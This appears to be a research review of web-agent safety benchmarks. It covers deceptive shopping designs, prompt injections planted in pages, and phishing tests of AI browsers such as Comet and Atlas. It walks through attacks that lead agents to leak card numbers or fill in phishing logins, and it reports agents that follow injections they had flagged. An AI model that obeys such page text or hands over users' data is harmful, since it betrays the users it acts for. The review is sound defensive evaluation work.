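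Ersoy and colleagues test a similar case, in which their shop adds a warranty to the cart. They count the agent as deceived if it clicks the checkout button without removing the warranty. Two other teams also test unwanted extras. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) add deceptive designs to live websites as the pages load. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) alter the cart or the total price in a simulated shop. The five teams would score the hotel booking differently.

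| Test | Agent pays for the room and breakfast | Agent gets stuck before the payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | Deceived | Not deceived |
| Cuvin and colleagues | Deceived, though the task can still count as done | Not deceived |
| Guo and colleagues | Deceived | Left out |
| Shi and colleagues | Unsafe, though the task can still count as done | Left out |
| Li and colleagues | Failure if the order no longer meets the request | Failure |

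Researchers cannot tell from the order why the agent bought breakfast. It may have missed the box, clicked carelessly, or assumed the user would not mind. A good first check is to run the same task with the box initially unticked. If 60 of 100 orders include breakfast when the box starts ticked and 5 of 100 do when it starts unticked, the tick accounts for about 55 of the 60.

Cuvin and colleagues made their clean pages by removing the deceptive element, and report that no agent was deceived on them. For a preselected extra, that result is nearly guaranteed, because an agent cannot buy something the page no longer offers. The completion rate on the clean pages is more informative, since agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks were not too hard.

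A second check is to vary the request. If the agent removes breakfast when the user says "no extras" but keeps it when the user says nothing, it can uncheck the box but treats silence as consent. Researchers have to decide whether that is a failure. Cuvin and colleagues think it is. If a user orders a bouquet and the shop adds a vase, they count the vase as contrary to the user's implied wishes. But a sample task in *SusBench* tells the visitor to order a pizza and keep all other options as default, so an agent that left a preselected extra in place there would be following instructions.

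Agents also fill gaps in a request when no deceptive box is present. Li and colleagues asked an agent for a product that was best on two preferences and changed only their order in the request. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

The agent's written reasoning can help distinguish between these explanations. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 deceptive designs, including a pre-ticked box that shared the user's information. Four agents left the box ticked, while the other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, stopped to ask the user. Two of the four, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, had mentioned the box in their reasoning, so they had not overlooked it.

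Asking the user for confirmation is sensible in a product, but in a test the user's replies have to be simulated. In *SusBench*, a small language model answered OpenAI's agent on the user's behalf and approved its requests for permission. An agent that relies on its user to catch unwanted extras would have lost that protection.

### Agents compared with people

Two of these teams gave people and agents the same tasks and published rates for both.

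| Test | Participants | People deceived | Agents deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, 600 generated tasks | 200 in total | 31.0% | 59.6–78.5% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, 100 tasks on saved copies of real sites | 200 in total | 33.4% | 55.0–71.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, 313 tasks on live sites | 29 | 32.5% | 31.7–37.6% |

People did almost equally well in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench*, but agents did about twice as badly as people in *DECEPTICON* and about the same as people in *SusBench*. False signs of popularity account for part of this difference. They deceived agents in 60 to 94% of runs in *DECEPTICON*, compared with 18% for people, but agents avoided them about 93% of the time in *SusBench*. In the example *SusBench* gives, the popularity claim promotes a free trial beside a button to decline it, and nothing in an ordinary shopping task calls for a trial. Some tasks in *DECEPTICON*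 are more open, such as buying the "best" air fryer, so an agent may treat popularity as relevant evidence.

The studies' results are much closer for unwanted extras. In *DECEPTICON*, people fell for hidden or preselected additions in 54.5% of cases, while the rates for agents ranged from 50 to 86%. In *SusBench*, people fell for preselected options in 55.9% of cases, and the rates for agents ranged from 63 to 87%.

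Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and agents overall, but their samples for each design were small. People avoided preselected options 44% of the time, while the Browser Use agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided them only 13% of the time. With about 30 trials each, even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online. Earlier research found that older and less educated consumers are more susceptible, so the agents might have compared better with a broader sample of people.

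Under one scoring rule, people and agents fail if they never click a link to details of an extra fee. People passed only 18% of the time and agents 8 to 15%, but some of those who failed may have had no reason to look at the details.

Tang and colleagues studied why people and agents fail to avoid deceptive designs. Their 22 participants skimmed pages and accepted familiar requests out of habit. But when a site slipped a duplicate item into the cart, 70% of those who worked alone noticed and corrected it. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the duplicate but checked out anyway.

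Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator for the other eight. Supervision raised avoidance of the pre-ticked box from 33% to 80%. Across the 16 designs, avoidance rose for ten, stayed the same for four and fell for two, but each figure is based on only about eleven people. Participants often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them even when they had not spotted the trick. They reported noticing fewer deceptive designs when supervising than when working alone, because they watched the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page.

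### Warnings and built-in checks

Telling an agent about deceptive designs has a limited effect. Cuvin and colleagues put definitions and examples in the agents' standing instructions, which reduced susceptibility by 12% on average. Using a second model to point out the deceptive element on each page reduced it by 28.6%. When Ersoy and colleagues gave agents step-by-step directions for avoiding one design, the agents still fell for it 43% of the time, although this trial covered only two tasks.

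Shi and colleagues told agents to check that the total equalled the item price plus shipping and tax, and to stop if it did not. GPT-5.1 still consistently failed to act when the shop raised the total by 20%. Under a milder warning, it had the highest completion rate on these tasks, 59%, so a developer who looked only at completed purchases would have ranked it first.

Changes to the harness have worked better than written advice. In the shop run by Li and colleagues, written advice raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of best purchases from 11.7% to 30.0%, while a harness that recorded the user's requirements and offered a check before payment raised it to 66.7%. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a defence called Veer, tested on tasks by Shi and colleagues. The agent was deceived in one of 315 cases with Veer, while systems without it were deceived at average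 rates of 9.5% to 38.1%.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents easier to deceive. Susceptibility rose from 38.5% with the smallest version of the Qwen2.5-VL model to 73.7% with the largest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 37.6% to 71.2% when the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens. In one run with the lower limit, the agent dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the promotion as a sign that the air fryer was worth buying, and bought it. More reasoning made no clear difference to the susceptibility of OpenAI's o3.

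Li and colleagues found the opposite. With all eight steering methods active, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Newer models also did better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs at low effort.

Part of the conflict comes from runs in which the agent neither completes the task nor is deceived. Cuvin and colleagues count these as resistance, which favors weak models, while Li and colleagues count them as failures, which favors strong ones. With the lower reasoning limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 16.4% of tasks and was deceived in 37.6%, so at least 46% of its runs ended in neither outcome. At least 70% of the remaining runs involved deception, compared with at least 73% under the higher limit. Most of the measured rise in deception could therefore come from the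 agent getting further through its tasks rather than becoming more gullible.

The zero scores for older models in *CAVEAT* may likewise partly reflect poor shopping ability in general. The gain from extra reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain this way, because at low effort the model already bought the best product every time in the shop without steering. This is the strongest evidence on either side, but high effort was not enough when Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products. The model then found the best product in 90% of runs without steering and in none of 50 runs with it. In every failed run, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

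The kind of deception probably matters too. In *CAVEAT* the true facts are always available, so an agent that reasons for longer can find them. Where the page contains false claims, longer reasoning may give those claims more weight, as it did with the air fryer. The models also differ in age, since Cuvin and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5.6 dates from July 2026. Running the same models on both sets of tasks, and reporting stuck runs separately, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

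## How results change with the harness, the model and the form of the page

Findings differ on whether more capable models resist manipulation better, partly because the studies used different models, harnesses and tasks. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in each of six harness configurations on the same tasks, from their test set WebTrap Farm. They found that the harness can matter as much as the model, and that a model can do well in one harness but badly in another.

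### What WebTrap Farm tests

The test set has 505 attack tasks. In 158 of them a page contains an injection, and in 187 it has a deceptive design, such as a pop-up or an unnecessary form field. These attacks are meant to make the agent enter private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. In the other 160 tasks the page is harmless, but the user asks for something harmful, such as a biased forum post. Those tasks don't measure exposure to web content, but the study's overall figures include them.

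Wu and colleagues adapted pages from earlier test sets, including AgentBait, and used only types of attack that at least two earlier studies had found effective. The attacks do not change, and the paper's reviewers warned that the collection would fall behind newer ones.

A script on each page records the agent's clicks, the text it submits, and any downloads or permissions it triggers, so scoring does not need the agent's logs, which differ between agents and are unavailable for closed products. For harmful user requests, GPT-4o judges the text the agent wrote. Its verdicts matched human reviewers' in 99.55% of the 672 cases they checked.

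The six configurations come from four open-source agents: SeeAct, Agent-E, Browser Use (once with page text and once with screenshots) and Skyvern (versions 1.0 and 2.0). The 42 combinations of model and configuration produced 21,210 attack runs in total.

### Separating a defence from an inability

An attack can fail because the agent avoided it or because the agent could not operate the page. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues paired each attack task with a harmless task that needs the same clicks or typing. For an attack meant to cause an unwanted download, for example, they removed the malicious content and had the user ask for the download.

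When an attack fails but the agent completes the harmless version, the researchers count a defence. When the agent fails at both, they assume it was not able to do the task and leave the case out. The formula is:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (successful attacks + defences)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each face 100 attacks.

| | Clumsy agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
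| Attack succeeded | 24 | 30 |
| Attack failed, harmless task completed | 36 | 60 |
| Attack failed, harmless task failed | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all 100 attacks that succeeded | 24% | 30% |
| Attack success rate by the formula | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% |

The clumsy agent looks safer if every task counts, but less safe once the cases it could not handle are removed.

In the real results, the correction changes the size of the differences between agents more than their ranking. Agent-E could handle 61.33% of the tasks and Skyvern 2.0 85.25%. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of all tasks for Agent-E and 36% for Skyvern 2.0, a threefold difference. The corrected rates are 20.24% and 41.99%, a twofold difference.

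The pairing can also misclassify a cautious agent. If an agent refuses to download a file even when the user asks for it, the researchers record the refusal as an inability and leave a real defence out of the count. That would make the agent's attack success rate too high.

The opposite error is also possible, because an agent can complete the harmless task without having noticed and rejected the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes "principled rejection", in which the agent recognises an instruction as illegitimate, from "incidental bypass", in which it ignores the instruction because it does not fit the current task. WebTrap Farm counts both as defences. An agent that relies on bypass may be much less safe against an attacker who knows the task and writes text to match it.

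### Results by harness and by model

The attack success rate for the open-source agents was 32.55% overall, 33.54% for injections and 35.27% for deceptive designs. The next table gives each open-source configuration's average over the seven models and adds two commercial agents, which ran only with their own models.

| Agent | Injections | Deceptive designs | Harmful user requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
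| SeeAct | 49.44% | 54.37% | 24.96% | 42.31% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.79% | 42.83% | 43.49% | 41.99% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | 40.55% | 36.17% | 21.17% | 34.08% |
| Browser Use, text | 35.38% | 37.13% | 25.87% | 33.84% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.04% | 24.02% | 32.75% | 21.80% |
| Agent-E | 25.16% | 23.01% | 8.48% | 20.24% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.67% | 22.12% | 9.59% | 16.85% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.29% | 25.51% | 1.45% | 15.14% |

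The commercial agents had about half the overall rate of the open-source ones, but much of their advantage came from refusing harmful user requests. Gemini Computer Use did slightly worse than Agent-E and Skyvern 1.0 against deceptive designs, and Skyvern 1.0 did better than both commercial agents against injections. Each commercial agent ran with only one small model (Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5), so the test cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

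The same runs, averaged over the six open-source configurations, give these rates for the models.

| Model | Injections | Deceptive designs | Harmful user requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.78% | 42.25% | 57.94% | 41.73% |
| GPT-4o | 35.86% | 46.57% | 32.15% | 39.12% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.48% | 38.99% | 44.73% | 37.34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.19% | 33.72% | 31.03% | 32.11% |
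| GPT-5.2 | 36.48% | 33.97% | 5.52% | 27.41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.59% | 29.47% | 10.81% | 27.38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.03% | 22.55% | 3.25% | 22.90% |

Injection success rates varied by 41 percentage points between harnesses but only 10 between models. The rate at which agents helped with harmful user requests varied more between models (55 points) than between harnesses (35 points). A model's record of refusing harmful requests is a poor guide to how it handles injections. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never helped a malicious user, yet injections succeeded against it more often than against Qwen3-VL-30B, which helped in more than half of cases.

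GPT-4o showed the largest gap of any single model, defending in 83.79% of cases in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. These figures cover all three kinds of attack, so they overstate the difference for web content. Averaged over the seven models, Agent-E's advantage over Skyvern 2.0 was 35 percentage points on harmful user requests, 15 on injections and 20 on deceptive designs.

The gap nearly disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a defence rate of 75.19% in Agent-E and 77.59% in Skyvern 2.0. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the seven models in Agent-E, but the highest, or close to it, in each of the other five configurations. A developer who chose the best model and the best harness from separate rankings would have got a below-average result for that harness.

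Wu and colleagues checked these patterns with a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed:

log-odds of a defence = harness + model + harness–model combination + kind of attack + task

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a defence to the chance of a successful attack. The task term accounts for some tasks being harder to defend than others. The harness, the model and their combination all had effects that chance could not plausibly explain (p < 10⁻⁴⁵). The result held when the researchers reclassified the excluded cases in the most extreme ways.

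With this many runs, a tiny p-value shows that an effect exists but not how large it is, so the percentages are a better guide to size. The researchers repeated the full test three times with two of the models, and the average standard deviation was 1.73 points. The 41-point gap for GPT-4o is therefore real, but the 2-point gap for Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be noise.

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and there are now newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the percentages do not describe current products. The harness probably still matters, though. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 overall in the Claude Code harness and 62.3 in the Codex CLI harness. In Li and colleagues' simulated shops, a harness with a check before payment helped GPT-5.6 Terra far more than written advice did.

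### Where the attacks stopped

Wu and colleagues used the open-source agents' logs to find the step at which each defended attack stopped. For each step, they divided the number of attacks that stopped there by the number that had not stopped earlier.

Agent-E stopped 78.99% of web attacks at perception. It extracts the text and controls that seem relevant to the task, so the injection often doesn't reach the model, and it sometimes adds a warning about suspicious content. Skyvern 1.0 stopped only 15.38% at perception but 78.17% of the remainder at planning. Its planning instructions keep the model focused on the user's goal.

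Agent-E stopped only 10.65% of the attacks that reached the planning step. It divides the work between several model roles, and one role can summarise a malicious instruction into a plan that another role then trusts. In all six configurations, the agent stopped fewer than 5% of the attacks that reached the action step. By then, an attack consists of ordinary-looking clicks and form entries.

These harnesses differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed one feature at a time. They used GPT-4o and a sample of 100 web attacks.

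| Change | Step measured | Stopped before the change | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E passes every page element to the model | Perception | 56.94% | 50.70% |
| Skyvern 1.0 loses the instruction to keep to the user's goal | Planning | 70.73% | 54.05% |
| Agent-E's planner also receives the user's original request | Planning | 19.35% | 43.59% |

The evidence for Agent-E's filter is weak. Its percentages correspond to 41 of 72 attacks and 36 of 71, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for giving the planner the original request is stronger, since the rate more than doubled, from 6 of 31 attacks to what appears to be 17 of 39. Including the request also takes little effort. The paper's reviewers noted that other conclusions, such as the weakness of screenshots or of planning by several roles, rest only on comparisons between whole harnesses.

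A harness can make a model less cautious, as happened when Skyvern 1.0 was filling in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. The agent was instructed not to give out sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It then submitted the form but missed the sign that the submission had worked, so it started again. Over repeated attempts it described the field first as unsafe, then as irrelevant and finally as necessary, and it entered the number. A better check for whether the form had gone through would probably have prevented the leak, even with the same model.

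### Harmful actions with no attack text

Some of the web attacks contain no injected or persuasive text, only the element that the attacker wants the agent to use, such as a card number field on a course selection form. Omitting the text is one of five wording types in the injection tasks and one of six in the deceptive design tasks.

Agents often took the harmful action even without attack text on the page. On the injection tasks, the attack succeeded against SeeAct 50.00% of the time without attack text and 49.37% with it. On the deceptive design tasks, the rates for Browser Use with page text were 41.27% without persuasive text and 36.30% with it. Wu and colleagues found in the logs that agents tended to treat any form field as part of the task. Explicit attack text sometimes made the model more cautious, which may explain why adding it did not always raise the success rate.

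Whether these cases should count as successful attacks depends on the category. In the deceptive design tasks they should, because the unnecessary request for a card number is itself the trap. An agent that enters the number has exposed it, whether or not the page gave a reason for asking. AgentBait reports the same weakness in tests that added extra fields without any explanation.

They should not count in the injection tasks, because there is no injected instruction for the agent to follow. They are more useful as a baseline. If an agent takes the harmful action just as often without the injection, the injection has had no measurable effect. SeeAct does this, so its 49.44% rate on these tasks, the highest of the eight agents, is evidence that it fills in forms indiscriminately rather than obeying injections. An injection filter would do little for such an agent, though checking whether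 the user's task requires each field might help much more.

*HarnessSafe* ran the same 279 cases with the full attack and with a clean source. The attack success rate was 25.8% with the attack and 0.4% without it, so the attack caused almost all the harmful actions.

### The same injections in four page formats

The harness also determines the form in which a page reaches the model. Khodayari and colleagues studied the effect of page format using injections they had found on the public web. They picked 100 different injections at random, took one page for each, and gave every page to 13 models in four formats, for 5,200 runs. They asked the models to summarise the page and read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead.

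| Format | What the model receives | Injection followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | A structured description of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The server's full reply, including HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of context. In HTML, the model can see that a sentence is in a comment or styled to be invisible, which suggests it is not part of the article. Plain text lacks these clues, so the sentence looks like part of the article.

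The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading, because both formats are long and often exceeded the amount of text a model can take in at once. Runs that produced no usable answer lower the rate without showing that the model resisted the injection. Leaving them out raises the rate from 1.1% to 1.4% for HTML and from 0.2% to 0.3% for raw responses.

That correction is probably too small, because long inputs caused the most failures among small models, which also followed injections most often. Small models followed 8.0% of injections in plain text. If every failed run had produced an answer and followed the injection at that rate, the totals would be about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses. Both are below 3.9%, so overlong inputs probably explain only part of the difference.

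The 3.9% success rate for plain text may be too low, because some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in this format. Converting a page to plain text normally drops comments, and HTTP headers are not part of the page. Khodayari and colleagues do not report how many injections reached the models, but the success rate among those that did could be well above that.

The choice of models also has a large effect. Three small models, each with eight billion parameters or fewer, produced 50 of the 81 runs in which a model followed an injection. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed an injection in 5 of 800 runs. A company would be unlikely to build a browsing agent on the smallest of these models, so the average across all 13 models overstates the risk for most products.

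The rates also do not estimate how many injections on the web would work. The researchers removed duplicates before sampling, so a text that appears on a thousand pages had the same chance of selection as one that appears once. The task was only to write a summary, with nothing to click or send. If an injection asked for an answer in German, answering in German counts as a success, but an instruction to delete files could at most change the wording of the answer.

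### Page format when the agent acts

Page format has had less consistent effects on agents that carry out tasks. The cleanest comparison in WebTrap Farm comes from Browser Use, a harness that ran with the same seven models on page text and on screenshots. The overall attack success rates were almost identical, at 33.84% with text and 34.08% with screenshots. Injections succeeded somewhat more often with screenshots (40.55%) than with text (35.38%), while deceptive designs succeeded about equally often with both.

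*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also found little difference between page formats. Injections succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. This is weak evidence that the format does not matter, because the samples are small. Also, even without attacks, the agent completed the user's task in only about a tenth of runs, so some injections may have failed because it was struggling with the site.

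The format mattered more in Cuvin and colleagues' experiment on deceptive designs. With the model GLM-4.5V, the designs worked in 45.0% of cases when the agent received only the accessibility tree and in 65.0% when it received a screenshot with marked elements. The agent also completed slightly more tasks with the screenshot (46.7% versus 41.7%), but that gain is too small to explain the rise in deception. Many deceptive designs work through colour, size and position, which an accessibility tree mostly leaves out. WebTrap Farm's deceptive pages rely heavily on form fields and written pretexts, which may be why screenshots made no such difference there.

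In the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both conditions included the accessibility tree with the injection in it. The other two experiments do not establish that the harmful content was equally available in both formats. Chen and colleagues did check this when they built BrowseSafe++, but they compared how well models detect injections in each format. Even with the injection present in every format, GPT-OSS 20B found 73.7% of injections in its best text format and 87.7% when a flag in any of three formats counted. Some models did much worse with screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 78 out of 100 in its best text format to 38 with screenshots. A detector for an agent that works from screenshots therefore needs to be tested on screenshots.

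### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

A model's behaviour also depends on its role. In BrowseSafe++, the fifteen models often followed injections that they had flagged when asked to classify the page. As classifiers, the models had a definition of prompt injection, worked examples and an instruction to look for attacks. As agents, they had a user's task and simulated tools for actions such as sending emails and submitting forms, and were told to carry out every step themselves without pausing for confirmation.

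Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page when used as a classifier. This percentage covers only injections that models followed, so it doesn't measure how often models followed injections they had flagged.

For comparison, the published scores imply that the fifteen models flagged, on average, about 78% of all the attacked pages in the same format. Models that followed an injection were therefore almost as likely to have flagged it as the fifteen models overall. Across the group, being able to recognise an attack gave a model little protection when it was doing something else.

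One old model, Llama 3.1 8B, distorts the average, so the results for individual models are more informative. It failed to flag the injection and then followed it on 18.95% of its pages, which could account for about 1,700 of the 2,853 cases in which a model followed an injection it had not flagged. In the table below, the middle column is an estimate from the published scores, and the last column gives the share of all the attacked pages with valid results in both roles.

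| Model | Attacked pages flagged | Flagged and followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 1.59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 1.97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 2.90% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 6.12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 12.66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 15.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 19.74% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised nearly all the injections, but Sonnet 5 followed ten times as many of the ones it had flagged as GPT-5.5 did. A detection score alone would not have shown this difference. The table does not rank the agents by how dangerous they would be, because even a change in tone or format counts as following an injection. Sonnet 5 resisted revised attacks better than the other agents in the stricter test, so it may often comply with small requests in a page while refusing more serious ones.

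The instructions probably account for part of the gap between the two roles. The classifier was told to look for attacks, while the agent was told to finish the job without asking questions. An agent might follow fewer injections in a product that lets it stop and check with the user.

Models also seldom mention manipulation in their written reasoning when their task is something else. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), models ranked options such as rental listings after reading an invented claim meant to influence the ranking. Most could tell that the claim was fake when asked directly. But when the claim appeared without supporting text, they identified it as manipulation in their reasoning in only 1.2% of cases. With supporting text, Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to object at a consistent rate. It objected in 10 to 32% of cases when the text came after the listings in the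 user's message, and in 6 to 10% when the text arrived as a search result, which is how a browsing agent would often receive it. Models may notice manipulation without writing it down, so these figures could understate how often they recognised it.

In six of the 5,200 summarising runs, the model's answer included a warning about a malicious instruction on the page, but the model still followed the instruction in the same answer, in one case by switching to German. A developer can make better use of a model's ability to detect injections by running the check as a separate step and withholding flagged pages from the agent. This takes the decision about flagged pages away from the model doing the task, but the agent also loses any harmless pages flagged by mistake.

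## Outside tests of commercial AI browsers

Wu and colleagues could put a different model into an open-source agent and keep everything else the same, but a researcher who tests ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet can only install the product, give it a task and watch what happens. Such tests are still useful because they cover the product people use, including any filters and permission requests its maker has added. But many published tests are demonstrations with few runs, and several come from companies that sell protection against the same attacks.

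### What testers can observe

Outside testers choose what to ask the agent and, if they build the test page, what the page contains. They can watch the agent's clicks, read its replies and record any data that reaches their own server. They usually cannot find out which version of the model is running, what standing instructions it has, or which filters the maker's servers apply to a page.

Refusals are hard to interpret when a browser is tested from outside. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington distinguish between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do. An agent that never receives the content of an embedded advert cannot leak it, but one that receives the content and declines to repeat it might still repeat it in response to a more persuasive injection. The two cases often look the same to a tester.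 Firefox was an exception because it displays the text it sends to the model, and that text left out embedded pages. Copilot, the agent in Microsoft's Edge, answered as if embedded pages did not exist, but the researchers could not confirm why.

Products also change during a study. In early trials, Atlas without its Agent Mode sometimes included embedded content in summaries, but not in the official tests. In late January 2026, during the tests, Chrome's Gemini agent gained the ability to type into web pages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an ongoing effort to find and patch attacks, so a result for Atlas may soon be out of date.

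Manual testing limits the number of runs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, ran open-source browsers 100 times on each pairing of test sites, but Comet and Atlas only three times per pairing, because someone had to operate the closed products by hand.

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft from AI browsers but did not name them because their makers had declined to coordinate disclosure of the flaws. Official documentation may also lack safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, lists no agent-specific safety evaluation or third-party testing for Comet.

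Outsiders can still carry out broad audits. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 kinds of measurement on eight products and 30 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices*, the products included Comet and Claude for Chrome, and the researchers examined five areas, including how the products handled unsafe sites.

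### Live phishing pages and the browser's blocklist

An AI browser has two chances to stop a phishing page, which imitates a trusted site to collect passwords or card numbers. It can first check the address against a blocklist of known harmful pages, such as Google's Safe Browsing, and show a warning instead of the page. This check does not depend on the agent's model. If the address is not on the list, the page loads, and the agent has to recognise the deception itself.

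LayerX, a browser security company, tested only the first of these defences. In 2025 it took the 100 most recent phishing attacks from public lists such as OpenPhish and PhishTank and checked whether five browsers blocked them. In October 2025 it ran a similar test on the newly released Atlas, which let through 97 of 103 attacks. LayerX does not describe an agent carrying out a task in either test, so the results do not show whether an agent would have entered a password on the pages that loaded.

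For comparison, the testing lab AV-Comparatives tested ordinary browsers against 250 phishing pages in November 2025 for its *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025). The test included no browser built mainly around AI.

| Browser | Blocked in LayerX's tests | Blocked in AV-Comparatives' test |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Not tested | 74% |
| Edge | 54% | 65% |
| Chrome | 47% | 41% |
| Dia | 46% | Not tested |
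| Comet | 7% | Not tested |
| Genspark | 7% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 5.8% | Not tested |

LayerX's test used only 100 pages, so the gap between Edge and Chrome could be due to chance. Edge alone blocked about 14 pages, Chrome alone blocked about 6, and they agreed on the rest. The much lower rates for Comet and Genspark are harder to attribute to chance, since 7 blocked pages in 100 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 3 to 14%. Atlas's rate is too close to theirs to rank the three.

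Blocking rates can also change quickly. In four tests by AV-Comparatives during 2025, Chrome's rate fell from 70% to 41%, while Opera's rose from 45% to 74%. LayerX compared Atlas with its earlier results for Chrome and Edge, so part of the difference could come from the date or the choice of pages, but the difference is probably too large for these to explain all of it.

LayerX's statement that Comet and Genspark users were up to 85% more exposed is misleading. The 85% appears to be the drop in blocked pages, from 47 in Chrome to 7 in Comet. Comet let through about 75% more pages than Chrome (93 versus 53).

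The effect on users also depends on how often the agent is fooled by the phishing pages that load. If an agent gave away data on one in ten of those pages, then at LayerX's blocking rates it would do so on about 9 of every 100 phishing pages in Comet and 5 in Edge. If it gave away data on only one in a hundred, the figure for Comet would fall below 1. Making agents better at recognising phishing could therefore protect users more than improving the blocklist, though the pages a blocklist misses may also be harder for an agent to recognise.

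The researchers disagree about why Comet blocked so little. Dia's results matched Chrome's on 97% of pages, which suggests that both used Google's Safe Browsing list. Comet and Genspark blocked pages only because of faulty security certificates, so LayerX concluded that neither used Safe Browsing. But Comet's settings showed standard Safe Browsing protection switched on, and Guardio's *Scamlexity*, another 2025 test, describes it as active. LayerX's comparison with Chrome is better evidence of how Comet behaved, but it does not show whether Comet lacked the feature, used an outdated list or malfunctioned.

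Public phishing lists are a limited test because they contain pages that somebody has already reported, which blocklists are more likely to catch. When LayerX tried a new page not yet on the lists, all the browsers let it through.

Many listed pages also stop working or block automated visitors. Earlier studies found that standard crawlers failed to reach as many as 61.1% of the phishing addresses on some lists. During work on *TraceScope* (2026), a system for examining suspicious addresses, 18 of 71 live pages blocked an automated browser but opened in an ordinary one. A tester who does not check that each page works could count a dead page as one the browser failed to block. That would lower every browser's measured blocking rate, but would not by itself explain a large gap between browsers tested on the same pages.

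LayerX says its own browser add-on detected phishing with 98% accuracy, but it does not report how many harmless pages the add-on blocked. A product could score 100% on phishing detection by blocking every page. AV-Comparatives also tested 250 harmless addresses and found no false positives in any of the browsers. LayerX had an interest in the comparison because it sells this protection. Akamai has since bought LayerX.

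### A fake shop and a bank's login page

Guardio tested the judgement of Comet's agent on pages that Safe Browsing had not blocked. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes Guardio as a consumer security vendor, so Guardio has a commercial interest much like LayerX's.

In the first scenario, the researchers built an imitation of Walmart's online shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. The agent found the product, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In other runs, it asked the user to complete the checkout or refused because the site seemed suspicious.

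Guardio says it ran the test "multiple times" but gives no count, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The test also started with the user already on the fake site, as if a misleading advert had led them there, so it does not measure how often Comet would choose such a shop on its own.

In the second scenario, the researchers posed as an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from an address unconnected with the bank. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet marked the message as a task, opened the link, asked the user to enter their login details and helped to fill in the form.

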